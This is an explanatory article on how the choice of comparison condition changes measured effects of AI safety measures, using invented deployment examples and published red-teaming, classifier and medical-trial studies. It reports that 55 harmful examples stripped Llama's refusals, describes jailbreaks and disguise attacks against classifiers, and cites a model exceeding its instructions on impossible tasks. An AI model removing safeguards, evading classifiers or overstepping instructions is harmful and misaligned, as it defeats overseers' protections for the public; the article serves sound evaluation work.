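# Defining the comparison condition when AI safety measures are tested across different deployments

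## What a comparison condition is and why the result depends on it

A safety measure is anything people add to or change in an AI system or its operation to reduce harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, an on-screen warning, or a person who reviews conversations. A deployment is an AI system as offered in a particular product or setting, with its own users, configuration and existing protections. A homework app, a bank's help desk and a programmer's command line are three deployments, even if they all use the same language model. To test a safety measure, researchers record how much harm occurs with the measure in place and how much occurs in another condition, then report the difference. This other condition is called the comparison condition or control condition, and medical researchers often call it the "comparator". It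 may be the system without any protections, the system with the protections it already had, or the system with a rival measure.

The comparison condition stands in for what would have happened to the same users, over the same period, without the measure. Statisticians call this the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, states that control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate the outcomes a treatment caused from those with other causes, such as the natural course of a disease or patients' expectations. Outcomes in AI deployments can also have causes other than the measure being tested, because developers update models and a product's users in March may want different things from its users in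 June.

For some safety measures, researchers can easily work out what would have happened without the measure. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared several ways of placing a content filter around a chatbot. They had the model answer each request once with outside filtering switched off, then worked out which answers each arrangement would have blocked. This method doesn't work for a warning that changes what users type next, or for a reviewer who interrupts an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) halfway through its work. In those cases researchers randomise, letting chance decide which users, requests or sites receive the measure, so that the groups have no systematic differences at the start, even in things that nobody thought to record. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises within the runs of AI agents, applying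 checks such as verification at random points, and reports that the effects vary substantially with the agent's action and situation.

### What a harm rate counts

A harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes divided by the number of opportunities for them, so it depends on what counts as an opportunity. Hu and colleagues report two rates with the same numerator, the harmful responses that users saw. "Harmful Exposure" divides this number by all incoming requests, and "Harmful-Response Rate" divides it by all the responses that users saw. If a system answers all of 1,000 requests and 20 of the answers are harmful, both rates are 2%. If a filter then blocks 500 harmless answers and none of the harmful ones, Harmful Exposure stays at 2% but the Harmful-Response Rate doubles to 4%, even though users see the same 20 harmful answers.

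The numerator also depends on the judge, often another language model, that decides which answers count as harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports results for one judge model under twelve different instructions. The harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3, one of the tested models, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instruction. Across the tested models, rewording alone accounted for most of the variation. A team that worded the judge's instructions differently for its two conditions could therefore report a large effect from a filter that did nothing.

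### One filter, three deployments

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has built a new output filter, a program that reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks the dangerous ones. Three operators add it to their existing systems. Deployment A is a consumer chatbot with refusal training, a filter on incoming requests and human review. Deployment B is a shop's assistant with refusal training alone. Deployment C is an in-house tool built on a freely downloadable model, with no refusal training or other protections before the new filter is added. The "no protection" row rests on the assumption that testers can remove every protection from each system, which for A and B means obtaining a version of the model that does not refuse. All rates are harmful responses shown to users per 1,000 risky requests, so they do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary traffic.

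| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Current practice | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Current practice plus the new filter | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Reduction against no protection | 190 (95%) | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Reduction against current practice | 10 (50%) | 60 (75%) | 160 (80%) |

If *c* is the rate in the comparison condition and *m* is the rate with the safety measure in place, the absolute reduction is *c* − *m* and the relative reduction is (*c* − *m*) / *c*. The table gives the absolute reduction first, with the relative reduction in brackets.

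Against no protection, the filter seems to help A most and C least. Against current practice the order reverses, and C gains sixteen times as much as A. The filter, the requests and the scoring are identical in both rows. The contrast is smaller in relative terms, but the order still reverses. The reductions for A, B and C are 95, 90 and 80% against no protection, and 50, 75 and 80% against current practice. Relative reductions can also mislead, because "the filter halves harm in Deployment A" is true but describes only ten fewer harmful responses per thousand.

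The 190 in Deployment A is the sum of two reductions. Existing protections lower the rate from 200 to 20, a reduction of 180, and the filter lowers it from 20 to 10. In Deployment B, existing protections account for a reduction of 120 and the filter for 60. In Deployment C, the filter accounts for the entire reduction of 160. A vendor who used Deployment A to advertise 190 fewer harmful responses would be crediting the filter with the 180 that existing protections already prevent.

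Even this split depends on which protection is counted first. Suppose the new filter alone would cut the rate on A's bare system from 200 to 40, as it does in C. The filter then accounts for a reduction of 160 if it is counted first, which leaves 30 for everything else, but only 10 if it is counted last. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the protections mostly catch the same responses. Hu and colleagues found a similar overlap in real systems. Filters that screened only the model's responses left more usable answers than filters that screened requests. The researchers attributed this partly to the model's own training, which already dealt safely with many of the requests that a filter would have blocked. An operator deciding whether to install the filter today already has the other protections, so the relevant figure is 10.

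### Why deployments differ

Before the filter is added, A, B and C differ only in their existing protections. Real deployments differ in more ways, starting with the model. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports harmful-response rates of 1.5% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 5.55% on average for the Gemma family. Model size is a poor predictor of these rates, since the larger Qwen model had the lower rate but the largest Gemma model had the highest in its family. An operator who changes models may therefore triple the harmful-response rate that exists before a new filter is added.

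The comparison condition also depends on the users, including the language they read. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave four closed-weight models an English request and a translated web page, changing only whether they were told to answer in English or in the page's language. The share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the page's language. Across languages, about half of the answers that turned harmful had been refusals in English. Refusal training therefore protects some users less than others, which leaves more harmful answers for an added filter to catch.

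The interface also affects the responses users get. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the same account of a quarrel that ended in an injury. They collected 30 responses per model through each of three interfaces: a voice app, a text app and an API (a direct connection for programmers). Every text app and API response urged the user to get medical care. Through the voice app, 25 of 30 responses did so for Claude and for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. None of the 120 API responses included a question about whether the user was safe, but 28 of the 30 from Gemini's text app did. The study used one story and small samples, and the apps and the API ran different versions of the models, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a test of a safety measure through the API alone would have used a baseline that differs from what app users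 already get.

Finally, staff implement the same measure differently. A team installing a filter must choose whether to screen requests, responses or both, and whether to remove flagged answers or send them back for rewriting. Hu and colleagues found that screening both let through less harm than screening responses alone, but gave less useful answers. Human review probably varies even more. The evidence for this comes from health care. In *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials*, Dawson, Turner and colleagues (2025) note that usual care can differ across clinics, countries and years.

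### Three things called "baseline"

People who discuss these differences tend to use the word "baseline", which has three meanings that yield different numbers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials that measure how AI access changes human performance. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, uses "control condition" for the comparison group inside one study and "baseline" for a reference point that allows comparison across studies or over time. It avoids using "baseline" for a measurement from before the study begins, though it acknowledges that many authors do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a measurement taken beforehand is no substitute for a randomised control group.

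In Deployment B, comparing the result with an earlier measurement can overstate the filter's effect. Suppose the operator recorded 80 harmful responses per 1,000 in May, installed the filter in June and recorded 20 in July, a drop of 60. Suppose also that the model's developer shipped an update in June that would have cut the rate to 50 by itself. A control group of users without the filter in July would have had a rate of 50, so the filter's true effect is a drop of 30. Such updates do happen without notice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had begun to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model. Because something other than the treatment may cause a change over time, the FDA classes before-and-after drug studies as uncontrolled or, at best, externally controlled.

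A baseline in the strict sense would be a different comparison, such as the published score of another developer's model on the same requests. If that score were 100, anyone could compare B's score of 20 with it, and next year's score too. But the gap of 80 would not show what the filter did, because the two systems differ in many ways besides the filter.

### Which question, and for whom

An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health agreed unanimously that a trial's purpose should be the main consideration in choosing a comparator (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). Its advice concerns treatments such as counselling, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation, but the logic carries over fairly well. To learn whether a safety measure works at all, testers compare it with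 no measure. To learn whether it improves on what is already there, they compare it with current practice, which can take several forms. To learn whether it beats an alternative, they compare it with that alternative, such as another vendor's filter or more refusal training. The panel groups current practice with rival treatments, but they are worth separating for AI deployments because adding a filter and choosing between two filters are different decisions. If a rival filter brought Deployment B down to 15, the new filter would be 60 better than current practice but 5 worse than the rival.

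The filter's builders first need to know whether it works at all, so early on they have good reason to want an easy comparison. Suppose a test has 1,000 separate requests in each group. In C, the estimated reduction would be 160 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 132 to 188. In A, it would be 10, with an interval from about −1 to 21, so the builders could not rule out that the filter does nothing in A, and might abandon it. Freedland and colleagues describe this danger in early research and the opposite danger in later research, where a comparison that is too easy to beat leads people to adopt something useless.

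Operators need the comparison with current practice. A's product team must weigh ten fewer harmful responses per 1,000 against slower replies and harmless answers the filter blocks by mistake, and a figure of 190 would badly mislead them. Medical companies have come close to this error. *Early technology review* describes a trial whose comparator was changed, on outside advice, to reflect current practice more closely, because the original plan would have produced results irrelevant to health professionals and payers.

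Buyers choosing between two filters need a fair head-to-head comparison. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on planning medical trials, warns that too low a dose of the comparison drug makes the new drug look better than it is. The nearest equivalent for filters is testing against a rival product left at a lax threshold.

A regulator, or a company's own safety board, may have set a ceiling on harm instead. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that operators compare usefulness only among arrangements that stay under their chosen limit. Whether a deployment meets a ceiling depends on how much harm remains, which the reductions in the table don't show. With a limit of 30 harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests, Deployment A already passed before the filter was added, B passes because of the filter, and C still fails at 40, even though it had the largest improvement on current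 practice of the three.

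## The same system without the safety measure

The most direct way to learn what a safety measure does is to remove it and change nothing else. This was possible in Deployment C of the three-deployment example because the new filter was its only protection. But most commercial systems have several layers of protection, and for them "without the measure" can mean three things.

Testers can use a pre-mitigation model, which has no safety measures and answers every request. They can also switch off one component of the deployed product, such as the filter on answers, and leave the refusal training in place. Or they can use the developer's previous release, which lacks the new measure but may differ in other ways too. In Deployment A, using a pre-mitigation model would give the reduction of 190, and switching off the new filter would give the reduction of 10. Using the previous release would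 count the effects of any other changes between the releases as part of the filter's effect.

### Capability before, refusal after

The fullest argument for testing pre-mitigation models is *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They define a pre-mitigation model in the same way, and add that it should be at least roughly as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. A post-mitigation model is the version after refusal training, filtering or similar interventions, and is normally the one the public uses. Tests on the pre-mitigation model estimate the harm a person could do with unrestricted access, while tests on the post-mitigation model estimate the harm that person could do through a chat window or an API. The second estimate is only a lower bound,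 since nobody can try every attack.

Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases:

| | Post-mitigation model refuses reliably | Post-mitigation model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation model lacks dangerous capabilities | Probably safe to offer through an API or as a free download | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
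| Pre-mitigation model has dangerous capabilities | Possibly safe through a restricted API, but the developer must guard the model's weights and not release them | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

A developer that tests only refusals cannot tell the upper left case from the lower left, so it cannot know whether a stolen copy would be dangerous. If it tests only capabilities, it cannot tell the left cases from the right. Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do harm or that it won't. They answer that the second test still helps with planning, because weak refusals in a harmless model are a warning about its successor. That is a fair point, but in making it they concede that one test may be enough for a single release decision.

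They then applied the scheme to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions of these models, so they instead gave the public versions about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a chemistry test that tracks dangerous knowledge but looks harmless enough that models almost never refuse to answer. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as openly dangerous requests, kept the 39 that a filter model classed as unsafe, and used another language model to grade the replies.

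On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and the other three with 10–15%. With cut-offs of 60% for capability and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o falls in the lower right case, o1 in the lower left, and Claude and Gemini in the upper left. A later summary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes both cut-offs as arbitrary. If the capability cut-off were 80%, all four models would count as lacking dangerous capabilities. The sample is also small, and only GPT-4o's compliance rate is clearly different from the others. With 39 requests, a rate of 15% has a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 29%, which includes the 20% cut-off.

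The same paper surveyed developers' publications and found that they rarely reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation tests. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported capability tests for Claude 3 and 3.5 but no post-mitigation results, while Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated that Llama 3.1 gave malicious users no meaningful uplift, but did not say which version it had tested. Alibaba published a cursory check of refusals, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly worked through APIs, which gave them access only to post-mitigation models.

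These findings describe models from 2024, and at least one developer has since changed its practice. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for both versions of the model on a test of running a political influence campaign. The "helpful-only" version, which has no training to refuse, fell well short of running a campaign on its own, and the fully trained version refused to try. The September card for Mythos 5.1 also includes a helpful-only version in that test.

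### When a model counts as unprotected

Part of the confusion in the older reports came from the terms they used for the models tested. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models, and Meta had run cybersecurity tests "without guardrails". Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic never stated how often its version still refused, and that Meta's supposedly unrestricted models kept refusing. A low-refusal model has had its own behaviour altered by the developer, while a model without guardrails may only lack external filters and may still have all its refusal training.

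The difference can decide whether a filter looks useful. Bowen and colleagues retrained five of Meta's Llama models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Before retraining, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 99% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Afterwards it refused none, while its score on the chemistry questions fell only from 54% to 52%. Suppose a vendor tests an output filter with these prompts and calls the comparison condition "without guardrails", which could mean either version of the model without the filter. On the original model, at most about one answer in a hundred is left for the filter to block, so even a perfect filter looks almost worthless. On the retrained model, the same filter could block nearly all of them.

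Retraining doesn't always eliminate refusals. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 still refused 21% of the dangerous chemistry requests afterwards, down from 64%, so it doesn't meet the definition of a pre-mitigation model. "Low-refusal" would be an accurate name if the refusal rate were given with it. Anthropic has since checked for leftover refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version. Another Claude model graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors and low helpfulness, according to a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

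The name "pre-mitigation" also suggests a stage of training before safety work began, which may never have existed. Developers often train a model to be helpful, to refuse and to meet other aims at the same time. In that case, no saved copy has learned to help but not to refuse, and Bowen and colleagues accept that the developer must build a helpful-only model specially. Because this model is trained differently from the released one, the two may differ in skill as well as in how often they refuse. Ordinary benchmarks can partly check for a difference in skill. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, both before and after retraining. Building a helpful-only model also creates a security risk, because a thief would want it more than the released version.

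### Switching off one component

Switching off a filter avoids most of these problems because the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. These language models screen requests and answers, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a dangerous field.

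In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a random tenth of the prompts that hired red teamers had written to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran them through the system with different safeguards in place. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and 14% on the model with its normal safety training. Adding a classifier on requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers cut it to 0.5%. The two classifiers therefore reduced the success rate by 13.5 percentage points compared with the same product with its classifiers off. The reduction is 15.5 points if the comparison is the helpful-only model, but 2 of those points come from safety training.

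The choice of prompts mattered far more than the choice between those two comparisons. In a second test, with improved classifiers around a newer version of the same model, attacks succeeded 86% of the time with the classifiers off and less than 5% with them on. The comparison condition in both tests was a safety-trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, but in the first test its rate was only 14%. The red teamers in the first test had been trying to get past classifiers and had often watered down their questions, which Sharma and colleagues think explains why even the helpful-only model gave so few harmful answers. For the second test, the researchers generated attacks automatically, threw out any that failed on a helpful-only model, and changed the grading. Neither the 14% nor the 86% is an estimate of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

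The rate of wrongful refusals also applies only to the system on which it was measured. The classifiers that the red teamers attacked, which reached 0.5%, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made them unusable in a product. The improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Because the 0.5% and the 0.38 points come from different classifiers, quoting them together describes a system that Anthropic didn't test.

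The research also used the helpful-only model to judge attacks. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as the average helpful-only answer. By that standard, no red teamer's report answered all ten target questions, after an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts. However, the standard would rise if a later helpful-only model gave fuller answers, so an answer that passes today could fail then without being any less dangerous.

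### The previous release as a stand-in

Once a measure is part of the product, developers tend to compare each version with the last. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2025 design and tested it against three newer ones. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red teamers found 13 such weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the old design (0.019 per thousand) and one weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design (0.005 per thousand).

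Those rates suggest an improvement, but one of them rests on a single discovery. If the attempts were independent, that discovery is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, so the counts alone can't rule out that the old design was as good. Besides the classifiers, the guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. They argue, about an earlier pair of designs, that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. The 2025 results make that plausible, since safety training changed the success rate much less than the classifiers did. Testing both designs with the same model would have made this assumption unnecessary.

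The fall in refusals also depends on which baseline is used. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a fall of 87%. Compared with the 0.073% in their table for the rebuilt old design, the fall is just under a third. The smaller improvement is probably the fairer one, because the 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations under rules about chemical weapons, whereas the 0.05% is a share of all queries under broader rules. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

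OpenAI's work on users in distress used a previous release as its comparison from the start. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The post gives three comparisons, and none used the same model without the new training. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses under each. Its last column is calculated from OpenAI's compliance rates. For example, a rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that failures fell from 73% to 8%.

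| | Live traffic, against the August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

For psychosis and mania, the measured improvement from the same update ranges from 39% to 89%. The choice of older model explains only part of this range, because the conversations and the judges also differ between columns. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The automated tests on mental health and emotional reliance probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model that merely failed on different cases would also score better on such a test. The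 addendum also reports some losses. The score on extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, and wrong answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

Another problem with the live-traffic figures is that OpenAI was changing more than the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced that some sensitive conversations would soon go to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 28 September, Willison (2025) quoted the head of ChatGPT as saying that tests of this routing had started. The updated model launched five days later. For self-harm, OpenAI links the 65% to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". The figure may well describe how much ChatGPT improved, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the training.

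Comparisons with a predecessor remain common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The claim mentions missing safeguards only for Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, the gap combines the effect of the safeguards with the effect of changing models. The essay *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts that OpenAI's claims about Astra in practice show improvement over Sol, but objects that a better score than Sol's doesn't make Astra well aligned in any absolute sense. A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

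### The case for removing only the measure

The main reason to compare a system with a copy that lacks only the safety measure is that the previous release is a weak stand-in for that copy. If both versions receive the same requests, only the measure can explain a lasting difference between them. But safeguards depend on one another. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes an imaginary developer whose classifiers block harmful answers and log them. The developer uses the logs to help ban accounts, and uses the attacks that the classifiers catch as training data for daily updates. Switching off the classifiers would therefore weaken the bans and the updates too.

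Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing bans separately. In the main test, the developer bans nobody but tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. Another team finds out how long a ban actually delays an attacker. The method assumes that these delays simply add up, which may not hold if the threat of a ban changes how people attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that testing single safeguards locates the weak one, while testing the whole set can expose failures that appear only in combination.

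Another advantage of the stricter comparison is that other people can repeat it if they have the same model version, requests and grader. But testers can usually hold constant only an endpoint, the model as programmers reach it through an API. The product that people use adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), web search, moderation and an interface, and the developer may change any of these. The study of four commercial models' replies about an injury found large differences between apps and APIs, and the model versions also differed.

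Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, matched the versions more closely. They put 401 questions on social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, with web search on and off, three times each. Accuracy differed by only 2–3 percentage points between website and API, but turning on search lowered it by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, reversed which of the two scored higher. The model often answered questions in one setting that it had refused in another. The questions were multiple-choice, so the study is indirect evidence about dangerous requests. Anthropic provides more direct evidence in the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which both report that safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A filter tested on the bare API would therefore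 have more failures to catch than the same filter on Claude.ai.

A product can also be weaker than the part that testers examined. During the 2025 red teaming, Sharma and colleagues found that a software error let people receive up to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Tests on an endpoint are good for finding out why a measure works and for checking someone else's result, but a claim about users also needs a test on the product.

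The last argument for an unprotected comparison is that it shows the worst case. Attackers can jailbreak a model, retrain it through the developer's own customisation service, or steal its weights, and Bowen and colleagues want developers to know what such people would gain. For most products, nobody would deploy the unprotected version, which is a good reason to keep the helpful-only figure out of advertisements for a filter. Sharma and colleagues treat the safety-trained model without classifiers as the usual deployment of the time. This objection to the unprotected comparison is much weaker for models that anyone can download, since 55 examples were enough to remove most of Llama's refusals.

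The pre-mitigation model only approximates the worst case. It may understate the danger if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, and it may also overstate what an attacker gets by evading the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while using two attack methods that disguise requests and answers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters with either method therefore has a much less capable assistant, though the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability less.

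Clymer and colleagues use the worst case as one step in a larger calculation. In their method, a developer first estimates how much harm would occur if the assistant didn't exist. The developer then estimates the harm with a helpful-only assistant, using a curve that relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the chance of success. Red teaming measures how much time the safeguards add, and the developer shifts the curve to match. The developer then combines the shifted curve with an estimate of how long novices are willing to persist, which gives the harm with the protected assistant. If, to use invented numbers, the three estimates are 10, 30 and 12 units of expected harm a year, the safeguards prevent 18 units. Their makers will want to quote that figure, but the decision to deploy depends on the 2 units that the assistant still adds.

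### Measures that nobody can switch off

Some safety measures cannot be switched off once they have been applied. A developer may filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model forget it, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum classes both as limits on capability rather than limits on behaviour. The definition of a pre-mitigation model does not account for these measures, because it treats having no mitigations and refusing nothing as the same condition. A helpful-only version of a model trained on filtered data refuses nothing, but its capability score already reflects the filtering. Comparing it with the released model would therefore not measure the filtering's effect.

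The clean solution is to train a second model on the unfiltered data and change nothing else. For a large commercial model, this means paying for another training run to produce a model the developer hopes never to use. Training a pair of small models is far cheaper, but someone then has to argue that filtering has the same effect at full size. That argument is risky because the Forum warns that models can piece together dangerous abilities from harmless material, and a larger model may be better at this.

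Retraining a model on the missing material takes even less compute, and the Forum notes that small amounts of such training may bring back what unlearning removed. The result shows how easily an attacker could undo the safety measure, but not what the model would have been like without it. A retrained model may recover less than it would have learned from unfiltered data, or it may learn more about the one dangerous subject than the original data would have taught it. The remaining option is the previous release, which requires no new training. However, it will usually also differ in size, data and refusal training, so a drop in dangerous knowledge from one release to the next could have several causes, and a general gain in ability could hide a real effect of the filtering.

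## Usual practice as the comparison

For an operator deciding whether to add a safety measure, the relevant comparison is usual practice, meaning the protections the deployment has when the study begins, whatever their quality. Usual practice differs widely across Deployments A, B and C, so researchers who study all three together must either keep those differences or remove them. Medical researchers have argued over the same choice for more than twenty years.

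### Kinds of usual care

Thompson and Schoenfeld (2007), in *Usual care as the control group in clinical trials of nonpharmacologic interventions*, define usual care as the full range of practices in which clinicians can tailor care to the patient, whether or not they do. They avoid the phrase "standard of care" because it implies a uniform or proven standard.

Silverman and Miller (2004) divide the control groups of intensive-care trials into unrestricted groups, in which the attending doctor chooses each patient's treatment, and "protocolized" groups, in which written study rules specify and restrict it. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) reprints these definitions. *Usual and Unusual Care* (Freedland, Mohr and colleagues, 2011), a review of trials of behavioural treatments such as counselling,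 describes several more kinds of control group. The right-hand column of this table extends the terms to AI, where they are not in established use.

| Kind of usual care | Meaning in medicine | Possible counterpart in AI deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Clinicians independent of the study decide each participant's care | Each operator runs and adjusts its protections as it would have done anyway |
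| Defined (protocolised or standardised) | The study sets one protocol for everyone, which may still prescribe different treatments for different patients | The study fixes one set of protections and settings for all sites |
| Enhanced | The study systematically improves usual care to solve an ethical or methodological problem | Sites keep their protections and all add, for example, a referral to crisis services |
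| Constrained | The study restricts some part of usual care | Sites keep their protections but agree not to install a rival filter |
| Standard of care | Participants receive state-of-the-art, evidence-based care that follows guidelines | Every site has the protections that the best available guidance recommends |
| Inadequate care | Participants receive the inferior services available to underserved, uninsured or captive groups | A site runs a downloaded model with no refusal training or filters, like Deployment C |

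Standard of care is the medical concept that carries over least well to AI. A cardiologist can often cite a guideline based on large trials, but an AI operator has much less evidence about which combination of protections works best.

Researchers can enhance usual care slightly or extensively. In ENRICHD, a trial of treating depression in heart patients, everyone received an education booklet, and the researchers told patients' own doctors about any major depression they found. In PROTECT, a heart-failure trial, everyone received care that followed the guidelines, which for some differed from their previous care. Researchers also combine the types, for example by adding health education while banning other weight-loss programmes, and often call the result "usual care". Freedland and colleagues warn that two trials with usual-care groups may have little in common except that name.

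They sort the conditions along two dimensions. Stringency is how much effect researchers expect the comparison condition to have on the outcome, ranging from inadequate care to standard of care. Uniformity is how alike the care is across participants. The two are nearly independent, since a group can be uniformly neglected or uniformly well treated. A stringent comparison shrinks the measured difference between groups, while uniform care makes a difference easier to detect by reducing the variation within a group. An evaluator who proposes to "standardise the baseline" across AI products must therefore also specify how stringent that baseline will be.

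### The ventilation trial

These distinctions came to matter in a dispute over acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that puts patients on a ventilator. Doctors set the tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight. Large breaths keep blood gases closer to normal but may injure the lungs by stretching them. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals funded by the National Institutes of Health, randomised patients to 6 ml/kg or 12 ml/kg. It enrolled 861 patients, 432 in the low-volume group and 429 in the other, before stopping the trial early because the low-volume group was doing better, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form* (2018). One of the investigators reports that mortality was 31.0% with small breaths and 39.8% with large ones (Arroliga, in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*),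 a difference of 8.8 percentage points, or 22% in relative terms.

The US Office for Human Research Protections doubted that 12 ml/kg was a fair choice for the control group, although the trial's report, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), gives 10 to 15 ml/kg as the traditional range. In a letter of October 2002, which the ARDS Network (2003) quotes in its reply, the office wrote that the investigators appeared not to have established systematically which volumes their own hospitals used. It also objected that they had left out a control group somewhere between 7 and 11 ml/kg, a range that may have included the most common volumes.

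The objection matters because a trial that compares two treatments without a usual-care group cannot show whether one helped patients or the other harmed them. Suppose that 31% of patients would also have died under their doctors' usual settings. Small breaths would then have saved no more lives than usual care, and the whole difference between the groups would be harm from the 12 ml/kg setting. If 40% would have died under the usual settings, the whole difference would be a benefit of small breaths.

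The network replied that it did not need to survey its own hospitals. Published studies, including a questionnaire answered by more than 1,000 intensive-care specialists, already described practice and agreed with what the investigators knew of their colleagues. Those studies showed no single practice to copy. Specialists' starting volumes ranged from about 6 to 15 ml/kg because two schools of thought ranked the competing risks differently and no rigorous trial had settled the matter. The network wanted to test one school against the other, and considered a routine-care group "neither necessary nor desirable" for that purpose.

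It also pointed out that the two sides were using different measures of body weight. Doctors usually set breath volume by a patient's measured weight, while the trial used a predicted weight calculated from height and sex. Measured weight was 20% higher on average among the trial's patients, so 12 ml/kg in the trial was about 10 ml/kg by measured weight, which the network described as very close to common practice in the 1990s. Finally, the investigators thought it very unlikely that mortality was lowest at middle volumes and rose on either side. They cited earlier case series and a small randomised trial in which patients on low volumes had done well.

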